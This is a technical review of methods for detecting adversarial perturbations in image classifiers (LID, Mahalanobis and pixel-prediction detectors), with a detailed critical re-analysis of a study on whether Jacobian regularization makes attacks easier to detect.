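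A perturbation can raise the LID by moving an input off the surface the data lie on. Suppose the neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 lie in a plane with the input, and the perturbation moves the input a distance h perpendicular to that plane. The distances become √(1 + h²), √(4 + h²) and √(16 + h²). The LID rises from 1.44 to 1.8 at h = 1, 3.8 at h = 3 and 10 at h = 6. A perturbation of the same length within the plane might not raise the LID.

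Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, built a detector that computes the LID in every layer of a network:

1. Take a batch of 100 clean images. Make an adversarial version of each, and a noisy version with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation.
2. Run all the images through the network and record the activations in every layer.
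3. In each layer, find each image's 20 or 30 nearest neighbours among the clean images and compute its LID.
4. Train a logistic regression on these values, one per layer, to separate the adversarial images from the clean and noisy ones.

For a new input, the detector finds the neighbours in a batch of clean training images.

Because the noisy images are labeled non-adversarial, the detector cannot succeed by measuring perturbation size alone. In the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network, clean and noisy images had similar LIDs, while Carlini–Wagner images had much higher ones. The direction of the perturbation therefore mattered more than its size. The detector's AUROC was 0.989 for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.824 for a single-step gradient attack, even though the Carlini–Wagner perturbations were probably smaller, since that attack minimizes perturbation size.

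### What the bounds on LID prove

Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, derived bounds that connect LID to perturbation size. An attacker moves a clean input a to a new position b, and c is a clean reference point. Let x be the distance from a to c, y the distance from b to c, and δx the length of the perturbation, so that δ is its length relative to x. Let F(r) be the share of the data within distance r of b. If the perturbation is shorter than y and the data set is large enough, then

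ln(F(y) / F(δx)) / ln(y/(δx) + η) ≤ LID(b) ≤ ln(F(y) / F(δx)) / ln(y/(δx) − η)

where η is a small positive number.

The bounds follow from the definition of LID. If F(r) grows as the m-th power of r, then F(y)/F(δx) = (y/δx)^m, so m = ln(F(y)/F(δx)) / ln(y/δx). The bounds include η to allow for growth that doesn't follow a power law exactly. For example, if 8% of the data lie within a distance of y = 4 and 1% within δx = 2, the formula without η gives ln 8 / ln 2 = 3. With η = 0.1, the bounds are 2.8 and 3.2.

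As the perturbation grows towards y, the denominators shrink, which raises both bounds. But F(δx) also grows, which shrinks the numerator, so the formula alone does not prove that larger perturbations have a higher LID. The evidence comes from experiments in which Weerasinghe and colleagues perturbed 50 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 along a gradient-based direction. Both bounds and the estimated LID rose as δ increased to 2.5.

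These perturbations were large. At δ = 1, a perturbation is as long as the distance from the clean image to the reference point, its 50th or 500th nearest neighbour. Typical adversarial perturbations are much shorter than the distance between two different images. The bounds were numerically unstable when δ was close to zero.

The experiments also measured LID in pixel space, whereas Ma and colleagues' detector measures it in the network's layers. In their CIFAR-10 network, LID separated Carlini–Wagner images from the others only in the dense layers near the output, and best in the last layer. A bound on the LID of the input therefore does not explain why the detector worked.

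One could apply the same bounds to a layer's activations, but δ would then measure how far the activations move relative to the distances between them. Regularization can change this ratio. Suppose a penalty doubles the margin but halves how far a given pixel change moves the activations relative to their spread. The smallest successful perturbation is then twice as large in pixel space, but it moves the activations no further than before, so it is no easier to detect from this layer.

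### Mahalanobis distance

Another common detector measures how far an input's activations are from those of the nearest class, relative to how much the activations normally vary. For activations f and a class mean μ, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their class means. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) turns this distance into a detector as follows:

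1. For each layer, use the training images to estimate the mean activations of every class and one covariance matrix for all classes.
2. For a new input, find the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance.
3. Change every pixel by a small fixed amount, in the direction that reduces this distance.
4. Recompute the distance to the closest class mean. The layer's confidence score is minus the squared distance.
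5. Combine the scores of all layers with a logistic regression.

The method assumes that each class's activations follow a normal distribution. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) cites some evidence for this, namely that classifying images by the closest class mean works about as well as using the softmax probabilities.

The direction of a change in the activations can affect its detectability more than its length does. Suppose the activations have a variance of 4 along one axis and 0.01 along another. A shift of one unit from the class mean gives a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5 along the first axis and 10 along the second.

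The distance to the closest class mean can fall as a perturbation grows. Suppose two class means are 10 units apart and the variance along the line between them is 1. An input that moves from one mean to the other starts at a distance of 0 from the closest mean, reaches 5 halfway, and ends at 0 again. An input pushed just across the boundary therefore looks the most unusual, and pushing it further, to the centre of the wrong class, makes it look like a typical member of that class.

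Shrinking the activations does not affect either detector much. If a penalty divides all of a layer's activations by ten, the LID stays the same because the ratios between distances do not change. The Mahalanobis distances also stay the same because the covariance matrix shrinks along with the activations. A penalty on the Jacobian therefore changes what these detectors measure in a layer only if it changes how the activations are arranged, not just their scale.

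### When going further past the boundary makes detection harder

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tested the LID detector on Carlini–Wagner attacks with different confidence settings κ. They trained a separate detector for each κ and tested it on attacks with the same settings.

| κ | AUROC, MNIST | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Attacks detected, CIFAR-10 |
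|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.892 | 0.991 | 89% |
| 10 | 0.860 | 0.939 | 65% |
| 20 | 0.786 | 0.832 | 43% |
| 30 | 0.778 | 0.829 | 43% |
| 40 | 0.819 | 0.829 | 40% |

Lu and colleagues do not report the sizes of the perturbations, but a higher κ usually requires larger ones. Larger perturbations were therefore probably harder to detect on CIFAR-10. This may be because the activations of high-confidence images lie deeper among those of the wrong class, as in the example with two class means.

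An attack that goes further past the decision boundary can be easier to detect. Ma and colleagues compared two versions of an attack that takes repeated gradient steps. One stopped as soon as the network made an error, and the other always took 50 steps, which probably carried it well past the boundary. On CIFAR-10, the LID detector's AUROC was 0.825 for the version that stopped early and 0.998 for the 50-step version.

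The extra steps had the reverse effect on another detector, which flags images if the network's predictions vary a lot when dropout switches off random units. After training on a single-step attack, this detector had an AUROC of 0.817 for the version that stopped early but 0.027 for the 50-step version. Ma and colleagues suggest that the 50-step images were so far inside the wrong class that the network's predictions varied even less than on clean images.

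### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

A detector can also examine only the image, without the network. Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018) took such a method from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*. Hiding a message changes individual pixel values slightly, much as an adversarial attack does.

The method predicts each pixel from its eight neighbours. It adds half of each of the four direct neighbours and subtracts a quarter of each of the four diagonal ones. Suppose the brightness around a pixel increases evenly:

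| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The prediction for the centre is ½(0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4) − ¼(0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.5) = 0.3, which is correct. If an attacker raises only the centre pixel by 0.15, the prediction is off by 0.15. If the attacker raises all nine pixels by 0.15, the prediction also rises by 0.15 and its error stays at zero.

The detector averages the differences between the actual and predicted pixels, giving less weight to areas where brightness varies a lot. It flags an image if the average exceeds the highest value among the 50,000 clean training images. In the tests, it never flagged a clean image.

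Schöttle and colleagues used projected gradient descent to attack two MNIST networks from Mądry and colleagues, one trained normally and one trained adversarially at ε = 0.3. For each budget, the table gives the share of the 10,000 attacked test images that the filter caught, including those that did not fool the network.

| ε | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
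| 0.10 | 52.9% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 98.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 0.35 | 100% | 32.0% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 84.8% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 99.9% |

Larger perturbations were easier to detect for both networks. But at the same budget, the filter detected far fewer attacks on the adversarially trained network. Schöttle and colleagues attribute this to the attacks changing more pixels, and changing them more evenly, so that each pixel can still be predicted well from its neighbours. The nine-pixel example shows why this would work, though they base the explanation on initial tests whose results they do not report.

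### Equal size and equal success

The results at a fixed budget do not show which network's successful attacks are easier to detect. At ε = 0.15, half the budget used in its training, the adversarially trained network should withstand most attacks. If a detector misses those attacks, it does little harm, since the network still gives the right label.

Detectability can be compared between two networks using perturbations of the same length (equal size) or perturbations that fool both networks equally often (equal success). The argument that regularization helps detection concerns equal success, because it depends on attackers using larger perturbations when the decision boundary is farther away.

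Suppose a detector's score is the size of the perturbation multiplied by a factor for how conspicuous its direction is. Attacks on an ordinary network need a size of 1 and have a factor of 1, so they score 1. Regularization triples the required size but changes the direction:

- If the factor falls to 0.5, a successful attack scores 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Attacks are harder to detect at equal size but easier at equal success.
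- If the factor falls to 0.2, a successful attack scores 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Attacks are harder to detect in both comparisons, although they are three times as large.

Regularization therefore makes successful attacks easier to detect only if it increases the perturbation size they need by a larger factor than it reduces how detectable a perturbation is per unit of size.

The MNIST experiment allows a rough comparison of attacks that are equally successful. The filter catches half of the attacks on the ordinary network at a budget of about 0.10, and half of those on the adversarially trained network at about 0.36. Schöttle and colleagues note that the filter starts to work at roughly the budget where each network starts to fail. Adversarial training seems to have raised both thresholds by similar factors. Successful attacks on the two networks may therefore be about equally detectable, even though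 attacks of the same size are much easier to detect on one network than on the other.

When images that the filter did not flag went on to the adversarially trained network, the combined accuracy never fell below 96% at any budget up to 0.5. With the ordinary network, it never fell below 50%. This is probably because the adversarially trained network resists most perturbations that are too small for the filter to detect, whereas some of them are large enough to fool the ordinary network.

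This does not show that the combination would work elsewhere. MNIST digits have plain backgrounds, which make pixels easy to predict, and the attacks were not designed to evade the filter. The paper also reports perfect separation for the adversarially trained network at budgets above 0.31, but its own results give a detection rate of only 13.7% at 0.33.

An attacker may also have no reason to use a large budget. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tested attacks on medical imaging models at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. Against convolutional networks, attacks with full access to the model succeeded 93.1% to 94.1% of the time across that range. A detector that catches attacks only at 32/255 would be of little use here, because an attacker could succeed about as often with a sixteenth of the budget. A comparison at equal success should therefore use the smallest perturbations that reach a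 given success rate, found with a minimum-distance attack like the one in the Sandia experiment.

### How detection varies with size in recent detectors

Some detectors from 2026 also depend strongly on the type of perturbation. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) measures how sharply brightness changes between nearby pixels, relative to the image's overall brightness. On one photograph of peppers, with a budget of 16/255, the fast gradient sign method raised this ratio to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its clean value. Projected gradient descent made the network more confident in its wrong answer but raised the ratio to only between 1.9 and 2.2 times its clean value.

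A smooth wave pattern with the same maximum change per pixel altered the ratio by less than 1%. The wave's smaller L2 norm, about half that of a gradient sign perturbation, cannot explain the difference, because halving the gradient sign perturbation would still raise the ratio by roughly 75% or more. The detector responds mainly to rapid changes between pixels, so it might miss a larger but smoother attack. The evidence comes from a single image, and the wave was not an attack.

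*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) compares an image's neighbours in a network's feature space with its neighbours in a space of pixel values rounded to prime numbers. A secret bit for each pixel decides whether to round up or down. For example, 0.38 becomes 38 on a scale of 100, which rounds to 37 or 41. An attack that shifts the features towards the wrong class should have a different effect on the rounded pixels, and the detector looks for this mismatch.

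They prove that, under certain assumptions, the gap between the scores of clean and adversarial inputs has a leading term proportional to

dσ²ε²

where d is the number of pixel values and σ describes how strongly the features respond to changes in the pixels. For a fixed network, doubling the perturbation size quadruples this term. But if a regularizer halves σ while doubling the ε that an attacker needs, the term does not change. The theorem therefore supports a link between size and detectability within one network, but it does not imply that a network with wider margins makes attacks easier to detect.

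In tests on CIFAR-10, this detector was over 95% accurate on 12 of 13 types of attack. The exception was Gaussian blur, at 85.7%, because blur changes both spaces in similar ways. In the same tests, the Mahalanobis detector was 91.3% accurate on projected gradient descent, 73.6% on the Carlini–Wagner attack, and about 50%, no better than guessing, on blur and rotation.

Catching larger perturbations can also mean flagging more clean inputs. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports a detector that caught all attacks on MNIST at every L2 budget tested. Its false positive rate was below 3% for budgets up to 0.2, but rose to about 17% at 1.0 and 80% at 3.0. Judged by catch rate alone, large perturbations would seem as easy to detect as small ones.

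A larger perturbation budget can also help an informed attacker evade the detector. In *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026), which studied network data rather than images, a detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.66 as such an attacker's budget grew from 0.01 to 0.5.

### What people can see

Regularization can also make perturbations easier for people to see. Tanay and Griffin showed that when a linear boundary is not tilted, an attacker has to make an input resemble the other class. Deep networks with smoother outputs seem to behave similarly.

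Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, argue that recognizable perturbations require two conditions. The ordinary loss must orient the decision boundary so that crossing it leads towards images of another class. The network must also be smooth, so that an attack following the gradient does not get stuck before reaching those images.

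They tested this by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different methods. They then started from random noise and changed it over 2,048 steps, with no limit on size, to make each network assign it to a chosen class. Their own visual assessment was:

| Training | Appearance of the resulting images |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Mostly noise |
| Defensive distillation, which trains on another network's softened predictions | Some patterns, but the class is rarely identifiable |
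| Input-gradient penalty | Recognizable parts, such as tyres, antlers or a mast |
| Jacobian-type penalty | Similar parts, but more scattered |
| Adversarial training, with one or several gradient steps | Often recognizable as the chosen class |
| TRADES, β = 6 | Recognizable, but less so than with standard adversarial training |
| TRADES, β = 10,000 | Not recognizable |

The last network labelled every image "ship", so its gradients contained no useful information about the classes, which supports the claim that smoothness alone is not enough. More robustness did not always make the images more recognizable, since TRADES with β = 6 was the most robust of the compared networks under attack but did not produce the most recognizable images. No independent observers judged the images, and unlimited perturbations of noise may look different from small perturbations of photographs.

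In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), people categorized images with perturbations made against either ordinary or adversarially trained networks. Perturbations made against ordinary networks had little effect on their answers. When the perturbations were made against adversarially trained networks, at an L2 budget of 30, about 90% of answers no longer named the original category. A perturbation of this size, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour photograph, changes each colour value by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

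Robust networks still respond to images differently from people in some respects. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) examined images that differ but produce a similar response in a network. People could interpret some of the images generated from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 much better than those from an ordinary one. But the changes that had little effect on the robust network's response were still partly specific to that network, and people did not always see the same category.

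A viewer who has no original image for comparison may see a perturbation without finding it suspicious. A faint antler may look like part of the scene, and grain may look like the result of a poor camera. If the perturbation makes the whole image look like another class, the viewer may agree with the network's wrong label.

The 2023 experiment did not measure detection, because it asked people what they saw rather than whether the image had been altered. Researchers could measure detection by showing people a mixture of clean and perturbed images and asking them to rate how likely each was to have been altered. The ratings would give an AUROC to compare with a detector's. The two may well differ, because a pixel filter easily catches the noise-like perturbations of ordinary networks, which people find hard to see, while smoother changes may get past the filter and still be visible to people.

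## Jacobian regularization and detection measured together

Eydenberg and colleagues measured perturbation size and detectability on the same networks while varying the strength of the Jacobian penalty. Several of their attacks search for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, so the experiment comes close to comparing the networks at equal attack success. They hypothesized that the penalty significantly raises a detector's AUROC on adversarial perturbations, even if adversarial accuracy hardly changes.

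### The experiment

The experiments used two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a small one with four convolutional and two dense layers, and ResNet-34, which has 34 layers. The Jacobian penalty was λ/2 times the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, with λ set to 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. Both networks also had L2 weight decay, and the small one had dropout, so they were still regularized when λ = 0.

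For each λ, they trained one version of each network from scratch and fine-tuned another. To fine-tune, they took a trained network, gave its final layer new random weights, and trained it for 20 more epochs with the penalty. They started from the λ = 0 version of the small network and, for the large network, from pretrained weights in the public PyTorch model zoo. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* had already applied the penalty after ordinary training in 2018, to protect existing networks.

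They attacked every network in four ways:

- the fast gradient sign method
- the Basic Iterative Method, which takes ten smaller gradient sign steps within a fixed budget
- the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack with confidence κ = 0, aimed at a chosen wrong class
- the Boundary Attack, also aimed at a chosen wrong class.

On the fine-tuned networks, they added an untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack, which accepts any wrong class, and a targeted one with κ = 40.

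Eydenberg and colleagues tested the LID and Mahalanobis detectors. They used 10% of the 10,000 test images to train each detector and 90% to test it, keeping only images that the network classified correctly both with and without random noise. They trained each detector either on the same attack used to test it or on gradient sign perturbations, which let them check whether it could detect unfamiliar attacks.

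### Results on the small network

The table shows results for the small network trained from scratch. The distances are mean L2 distances under the targeted Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), and the last four columns are AUROCs. "GS" stands for gradient sign, and the arrow separates the attack used to train the detector from the one used to test it.

| λ | Clean accuracy | CW distance | LID, GS → CW | LID, CW → CW | Mahalanobis, CW → CW | LID, GS → GS |
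|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3% | 1.39 | 0.795 | 0.811 | 0.551 | 0.651 |
| 0.001 | 78.3% | 1.76 | 0.796 | 0.874 | 0.634 | 0.586 |
| 0.005 | 77.8% | 2.38 | 0.797 | 0.897 | 0.570 | 0.562 |
| 0.01 | 77.2% | 2.78 | 0.845 | 0.896 | 0.569 | 0.560 |
| 0.05 | 74.0% | 3.81 | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.679 | 0.550 |
| 0.1 | 73.8% | 4.31 | 0.832 | 0.903 | 0.612 | 0.533 |
| 0.5 | 62.8% | 6.73 | 0.740 | 0.862 | 0.627 | 0.522 |
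| 1 | 57.1% | 8.59 | 0.794 | 0.874 | 0.629 | 0.517 |

A weak penalty (λ = 0.01) doubled the Carlini–Wagner distance and raised the AUROC of the LID detector trained on that attack from 0.811 to 0.896. Clean accuracy fell by only 2 points.

Above λ = 0.01, detectability no longer rose with perturbation size. By λ = 1, the distance had tripled again and clean accuracy had fallen another 20 points, but the AUROC had fallen from 0.896 to 0.874. For the detector trained on gradient sign perturbations, the AUROC fell from 0.845 back to its starting value of 0.794.

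Robustness and detectability diverge more clearly under untargeted attacks. On the fine-tuned small network, the mean distance of the untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack grew from 0.82 at λ = 0 to 3.49 at λ = 1. The AUROC of the LID detector trained on this attack rose from 0.793 to 0.828 at λ = 0.001 and then fell to 0.616. An attacker seeking any misclassification would therefore have needed perturbations about four times as large on the most strongly regularized network as on the unregularized one, but would have been harder to detect.

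One possible reason is that the penalty made the network's activations respond less to each unit of pixel change. The test images also differ between networks, because each network's detectors received only images that the network classified correctly. The λ = 1 network classified 57% of images correctly, so its test images left out many that the λ = 0 network classified correctly.

The targeted Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded almost every time, leaving adversarial accuracy at 2.3% at λ = 0 and 5.2% at λ = 1. This small rise may not reflect robustness, since the Boundary Attack gave exactly the same figures on this network at every λ. A likely explanation is that both attacks targeted the class numbered one above the network's prediction, although Eydenberg and colleagues describe the target as one above the true class. If the network had already misclassified an image, the target would sometimes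 be the true class, and a successful attack would correct the error. If errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, this would happen for one ninth of the error rate, which is 20.7%/9 = 2.3% of images at λ = 0 and 42.9%/9 = 4.8% at λ = 1.

With the gradient sign attack, the perturbation size is the same at every λ, and the LID detector's AUROC fell from 0.651 at λ = 0 to 0.517, close to chance, at λ = 1. But the attack also did little damage at λ = 1, where it lowered the network's accuracy only from 57.1% to 55.4%. At λ = 0, it lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 46.2%. The AUROC includes failed attacks as well as successful ones, so most of the perturbations that the detector missed at λ = 1 caused no error.

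### Does the hypothesis hold?

Eydenberg and colleagues conclude that their hypothesis holds in most cases. They report that, with the penalty, either attacks fail more often or the attacker must make larger, more detectable perturbations. They add that the improvement depends on the attack and on the network's accuracy without the penalty. The small network gained more from the penalty, but the large one had the best detection scores.

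The tables support a narrower conclusion for networks trained from scratch. They include 112 comparisons with λ = 0, covering two networks, two detectors, four attacks and seven positive values of λ. When the detectors were trained on gradient sign perturbations, the penalty raised the AUROC in only 43 of these comparisons. With the best λ chosen for each combination of network, detector and attack, it raised the AUROC in 11 of 16 cases, but the best of seven noisy results will often beat a single result by chance.

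For detectors trained on the attack under test, all 28 comparisons on the small network favoured the penalty against the Carlini–Wagner and Boundary attacks, but only 7 of 28 did on the large network. These comparisons are not independent, because each set shares one λ = 0 network and the two attacks gave very similar results throughout.

### How much of the variation is noise

The tables for the small network contain an accidental repeat. The λ = 0 columns for training from scratch and for fine-tuning appear to describe the same network, with 79.3% clean accuracy in both and mean Carlini–Wagner distances of 1.390 and 1.389. Differences in AUROC between the columns therefore show roughly how much the results change when one generates the noisy images again and retrains the detector. For LID, the two columns are:

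| Detector trained on | Tested on | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign | Gradient sign | 0.651 | 0.560 |
| Gradient sign | Basic Iterative | 0.640 | 0.465 |
| Gradient sign | Carlini–Wagner | 0.795 | 0.789 |
| Basic Iterative | Basic Iterative | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| Carlini–Wagner | Carlini–Wagner | 0.811 | 0.813 |

Detectors trained on gradient sign perturbations are much less repeatable than the others, at least on the two fixed-budget attacks. If the gradient sign AUROC at λ = 0 were 0.560 instead of 0.651, its fall to 0.517 at λ = 1 would be about a third as large. Some of the fall is probably real, because the AUROC also falls among the penalized networks alone, from 0.586 to 0.517 with training from scratch and from 0.653 to 0.510 with fine-tuning.

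The repeat does not show how much retraining the network itself would change the results. The Mahalanobis scores suggest that it could change them a lot. As λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1, the AUROC values in the first table are 0.634, 0.570, 0.569, 0.679 and 0.612, which does not look like the effect of a steadily increasing penalty. Sampling error is too small to explain jumps of this size, because with several thousand test images, an AUROC near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.005.

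This uncertainty affects one of the study's main examples. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack on the fine-tuned small network, the Mahalanobis detector trained on gradient sign perturbations had an AUROC of 0.483 at λ = 0 and 0.674 at λ = 0.01. Eydenberg and colleagues call the second figure statistically significant but report no test. When they trained the network from scratch with λ = 0.01, the AUROC was 0.485.

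The LID improvement on the small network is more convincing. With the detector trained on Carlini–Wagner perturbations, the ten networks with penalties between 0.001 and 0.1 (five trained from scratch and five fine-tuned) all have AUROCs between 0.874 and 0.912, well above the 0.811 and 0.813 at λ = 0. However, the baseline figures come from a single network, which might have been unusually poor for detection. The Sandia tables appear to have one training run per setting, whereas *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, a 2019 MNIST study, trained ten networks with different random seeds at each gradient size to obtain confidence intervals.

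Baselines also vary widely between studies. Ma and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.933 on CIFAR-10 for a LID detector trained on gradient sign perturbations and tested on Carlini–Wagner ones, while *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (2019) measured 0.66. Eydenberg and colleagues' two networks scored 0.795 and 0.939 without the penalty. The choice of network and attack settings can therefore matter more than the penalty.

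### The large network

The next table gives five of the eight penalty strengths for the large network. The AUROCs are for LID detectors trained and tested on the targeted Carlini–Wagner attack.

| λ | Scratch: clean accuracy | Scratch: distance | Scratch: AUROC | Fine-tuned: clean accuracy | Fine-tuned: distance | Fine-tuned: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.7% | 1.27 | 0.958 | 84.7% | 1.27 | 0.959 |
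| 0.001 | 83.1% | 1.31 | 0.964 | 89.6% | 1.09 | 0.984 |
| 0.01 | 82.3% | 1.64 | 0.951 | 89.2% | 1.24 | 0.978 |
| 0.1 | 82.2% | 2.20 | 0.959 | 90.3% | 1.39 | 0.981 |
| 1 | 80.7% | 2.97 | 0.935 | 90.5% | 1.78 | 0.982 |

When Eydenberg and colleagues trained the network from scratch, the distance more than doubled, but the LID detector did slightly worse at λ = 1 than at λ = 0. Over the same change in λ, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.667. LID had little room to improve, but the Mahalanobis detector had plenty, so a ceiling effect does not explain its decline.

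The fine-tuned results, in which clean accuracy and AUROC are both higher with the penalty, are weaker evidence for the hypothesis than they seem. The λ = 0 row appears to be the network trained from scratch, not a fine-tuned network without the penalty, because it has the same clean accuracy and almost the same distance and AUROC as the λ = 0 network in the left half of the table. The change from λ = 0 to 0.001 therefore combines the penalty with the switch to ready-made weights. The ready-made weights are the more likely cause of the 5-point rise in clean accuracy, because the same penalty lowered accuracy in training from scratch.

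This change also conflicts with the proposed mechanism, because the AUROC rose from 0.959 to 0.984 even though the distance fell from 1.27 to 1.09. Among the fine-tuned networks with a penalty, the distance grew by 63% as λ rose from 0.001 to 1, but the AUROC stayed at about 0.98. These networks provide no evidence that a stronger penalty makes attacks easier to detect, although an AUROC so close to 1 leaves little room for improvement.

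Eydenberg and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning is generally better than training with the penalty from the start. They suggest that a network's inner layers learn general features, which fine-tuning preserves, while its final layer learns to separate the classes. Their experiment doesn't rule out longer training or better starting weights as the explanation. The small network trained for 15 epochs from scratch but for 35 in total when fine-tuned. A fairer baseline would start from the same weights, replace the final layer in the same way, and train for the same 20 epochs at λ = 0.

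### High-confidence attacks

The study's largest improvement in detection was for the Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 40. On the fine-tuned small network, a penalty of λ = 0.01 raised the AUROC of the LID detector trained on gradient sign perturbations from 0.001 to 0.995. Eydenberg and colleagues suggest that regularization may counter detectors' known weakness against high-confidence attacks.

| λ | Accuracy under attack | Distance | LID, GS-trained | LID, same attack | Mahalanobis, GS-trained | Mahalanobis, same attack |
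|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 7.6 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.691 | 0.977 |
| 0.001 | 1.8% | 10.8 | 0.941 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.996 |
| 0.005 | 2.3% | 21.5 | 0.966 | 0.999 | 0.060 | 0.998 |
| 0.01 | 2.3% | 35.2 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.052 | 0.943 |
| 0.05 | 9.0% | 53.8 | 0.788 | 0.963 | 0.734 | 0.996 |
| 0.1 | 10.0% | 54.8 | 0.785 | 0.977 | 0.392 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 54.4 | 0.741 | 0.993 | 0.592 | 1.000 |
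| 1 | 10.0% | 54.3 | 0.666 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The AUROC of 0.001 means the scores separated adversarial from clean images almost perfectly, but rated the clean images as more likely to be adversarial. The LID detector trained on the same attack scored 0.999 at λ = 0, so these adversarial images were already easy to distinguish from clean ones without the penalty.

A detector that combines several layers can easily get the order wrong. Suppose clean images have a LID of 10 in each of two layers, noisy images have 12 in each, and gradient sign images have 11 in the first and 10 in the second. Subtracting the second value from the first gives 0 for clean and noisy images and 1 for gradient sign images, so the difference is a good score for this training set. But a high-confidence image with values of 12 and 25 would score −13 and look less suspicious than any clean image. Training on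 high-confidence images would reverse the signs of the weights.

The LID detector with the AUROC of 0.001 was poor even on gradient sign perturbations, the attack it was trained on, where its AUROC was only 0.560. Another detector trained on what seems to be the same network reached 0.651, so a detector with different weights might have ranked the high-confidence images correctly even without the penalty.

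A penalty of λ = 0.01 had the opposite effect on the Mahalanobis detector, lowering the AUROC of the version trained on gradient sign perturbations from 0.691 to 0.052. Eydenberg and colleagues highlight an improvement from 0.691 to 0.999 for this detector, but it occurs only at λ = 1, where clean accuracy is 64.4%. Choosing the penalty that worked best for LID would have made the Mahalanobis detector miss nearly all of these attacks.

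A fixed κ is also harder to meet on a regularized network. With κ = 40, the target class's logit must exceed every other logit by 40. On the unpenalized network, raising κ from 0 to 40 increased the mean distance by 6.3, so the logit gap grew by about 6.4 per unit of distance beyond the boundary. At λ = 0.01, the mean distance increased by 32.6, so the gap grew by only about 1.2 per unit. The penalty therefore reduced this slope about fivefold, while the distance to the boundary not quite doubled. Like the results of Hoffman and colleagues, this suggests that much of the penalty's effect was to shrink the logits. A better comparison would choose κ in proportion to each network's typical logit gap.

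Lu and colleagues, by contrast, had found that LID detectors trained on the same attack and confidence they were tested on mostly caught less than half of the perturbations on CIFAR-10, and tended to do worse as confidence rose. When they trained the LID detector on five confidence levels together, every AUROC was below 0.85 and every detection rate below 45%. The two studies used different networks, and the same κ can require very different perturbations if one network has larger logits. The 0.999 in the Sandia study is therefore not evidence that LID detects high-confidence attacks in general.

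### Attacks that probably failed

At λ = 0.05 and above, the high-confidence attack seems to have failed on most images. A successful attack aimed at a wrong class should leave accuracy near zero, but accuracy was 9% to 10%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. On the fine-tuned large network, accuracy was 9.8% at λ = 0 and 10.0% at all other values of λ, with mean distances between 61.9 and 67.5.

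These distances are implausibly large if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Two CIFAR-10 images can then be at most √3072 ≈ 55.4 apart, and only if every value changes from one extreme to the other. The large network's distances exceed this limit, so they must be on another scale. Eydenberg and colleagues say they normalized the images but do not give the scale of the distances. Normalization usually subtracts the mean pixel value and divides by the standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10.

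On that scale, normalized pixel values have an average square of 1, so a typical image has a squared length of about 3,072 and is about 55 from a blank image of all zeros. If the software recorded a blank image whenever the attack failed, the mean distance would be close to the 54.3 to 54.8 in the table. The network would also give every blank image the same label, which would be right for exactly 10% of the test set. The large network's distances of 66 to 67 would also fit if its preprocessing divided pixel values by about 0.20, as some CIFAR-10 code does.

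Blank images would also explain the erratic detection scores. If all the attacked images are identical, a detector gives them nearly the same score, and the AUROC depends only on how many clean images score lower. For the fine-tuned large network, the Mahalanobis detector trained on gradient sign perturbations had AUROCs of 0.974 at λ = 0.001, 0.534 at λ = 0.1 and 0.167 at λ = 1. The version trained on the high-confidence attack had an AUROC of 1.000 at every λ, as expected if it only had to recognize a blank image.

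This is an inference from the numbers, because Eydenberg and colleagues do not describe how they handled failed attacks. They used Foolbox, a software library of adversarial attacks. According to the *FAQ* for an older version, a failed attack returned no image and an infinite distance. The reported averages are finite, which suggests that they used another version or substituted something for the failures. Either way, the high-confidence results on the large network and at strong penalties are not good evidence about adversarial perturbations.

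### What the missing scale leaves uncertain

The scale does not affect comparisons within one network, so the Carlini–Wagner distance on the small network grew by a factor of 6.2 whatever the units. Comparing distances between the two networks is less reliable, because the networks may have used different normalizations.

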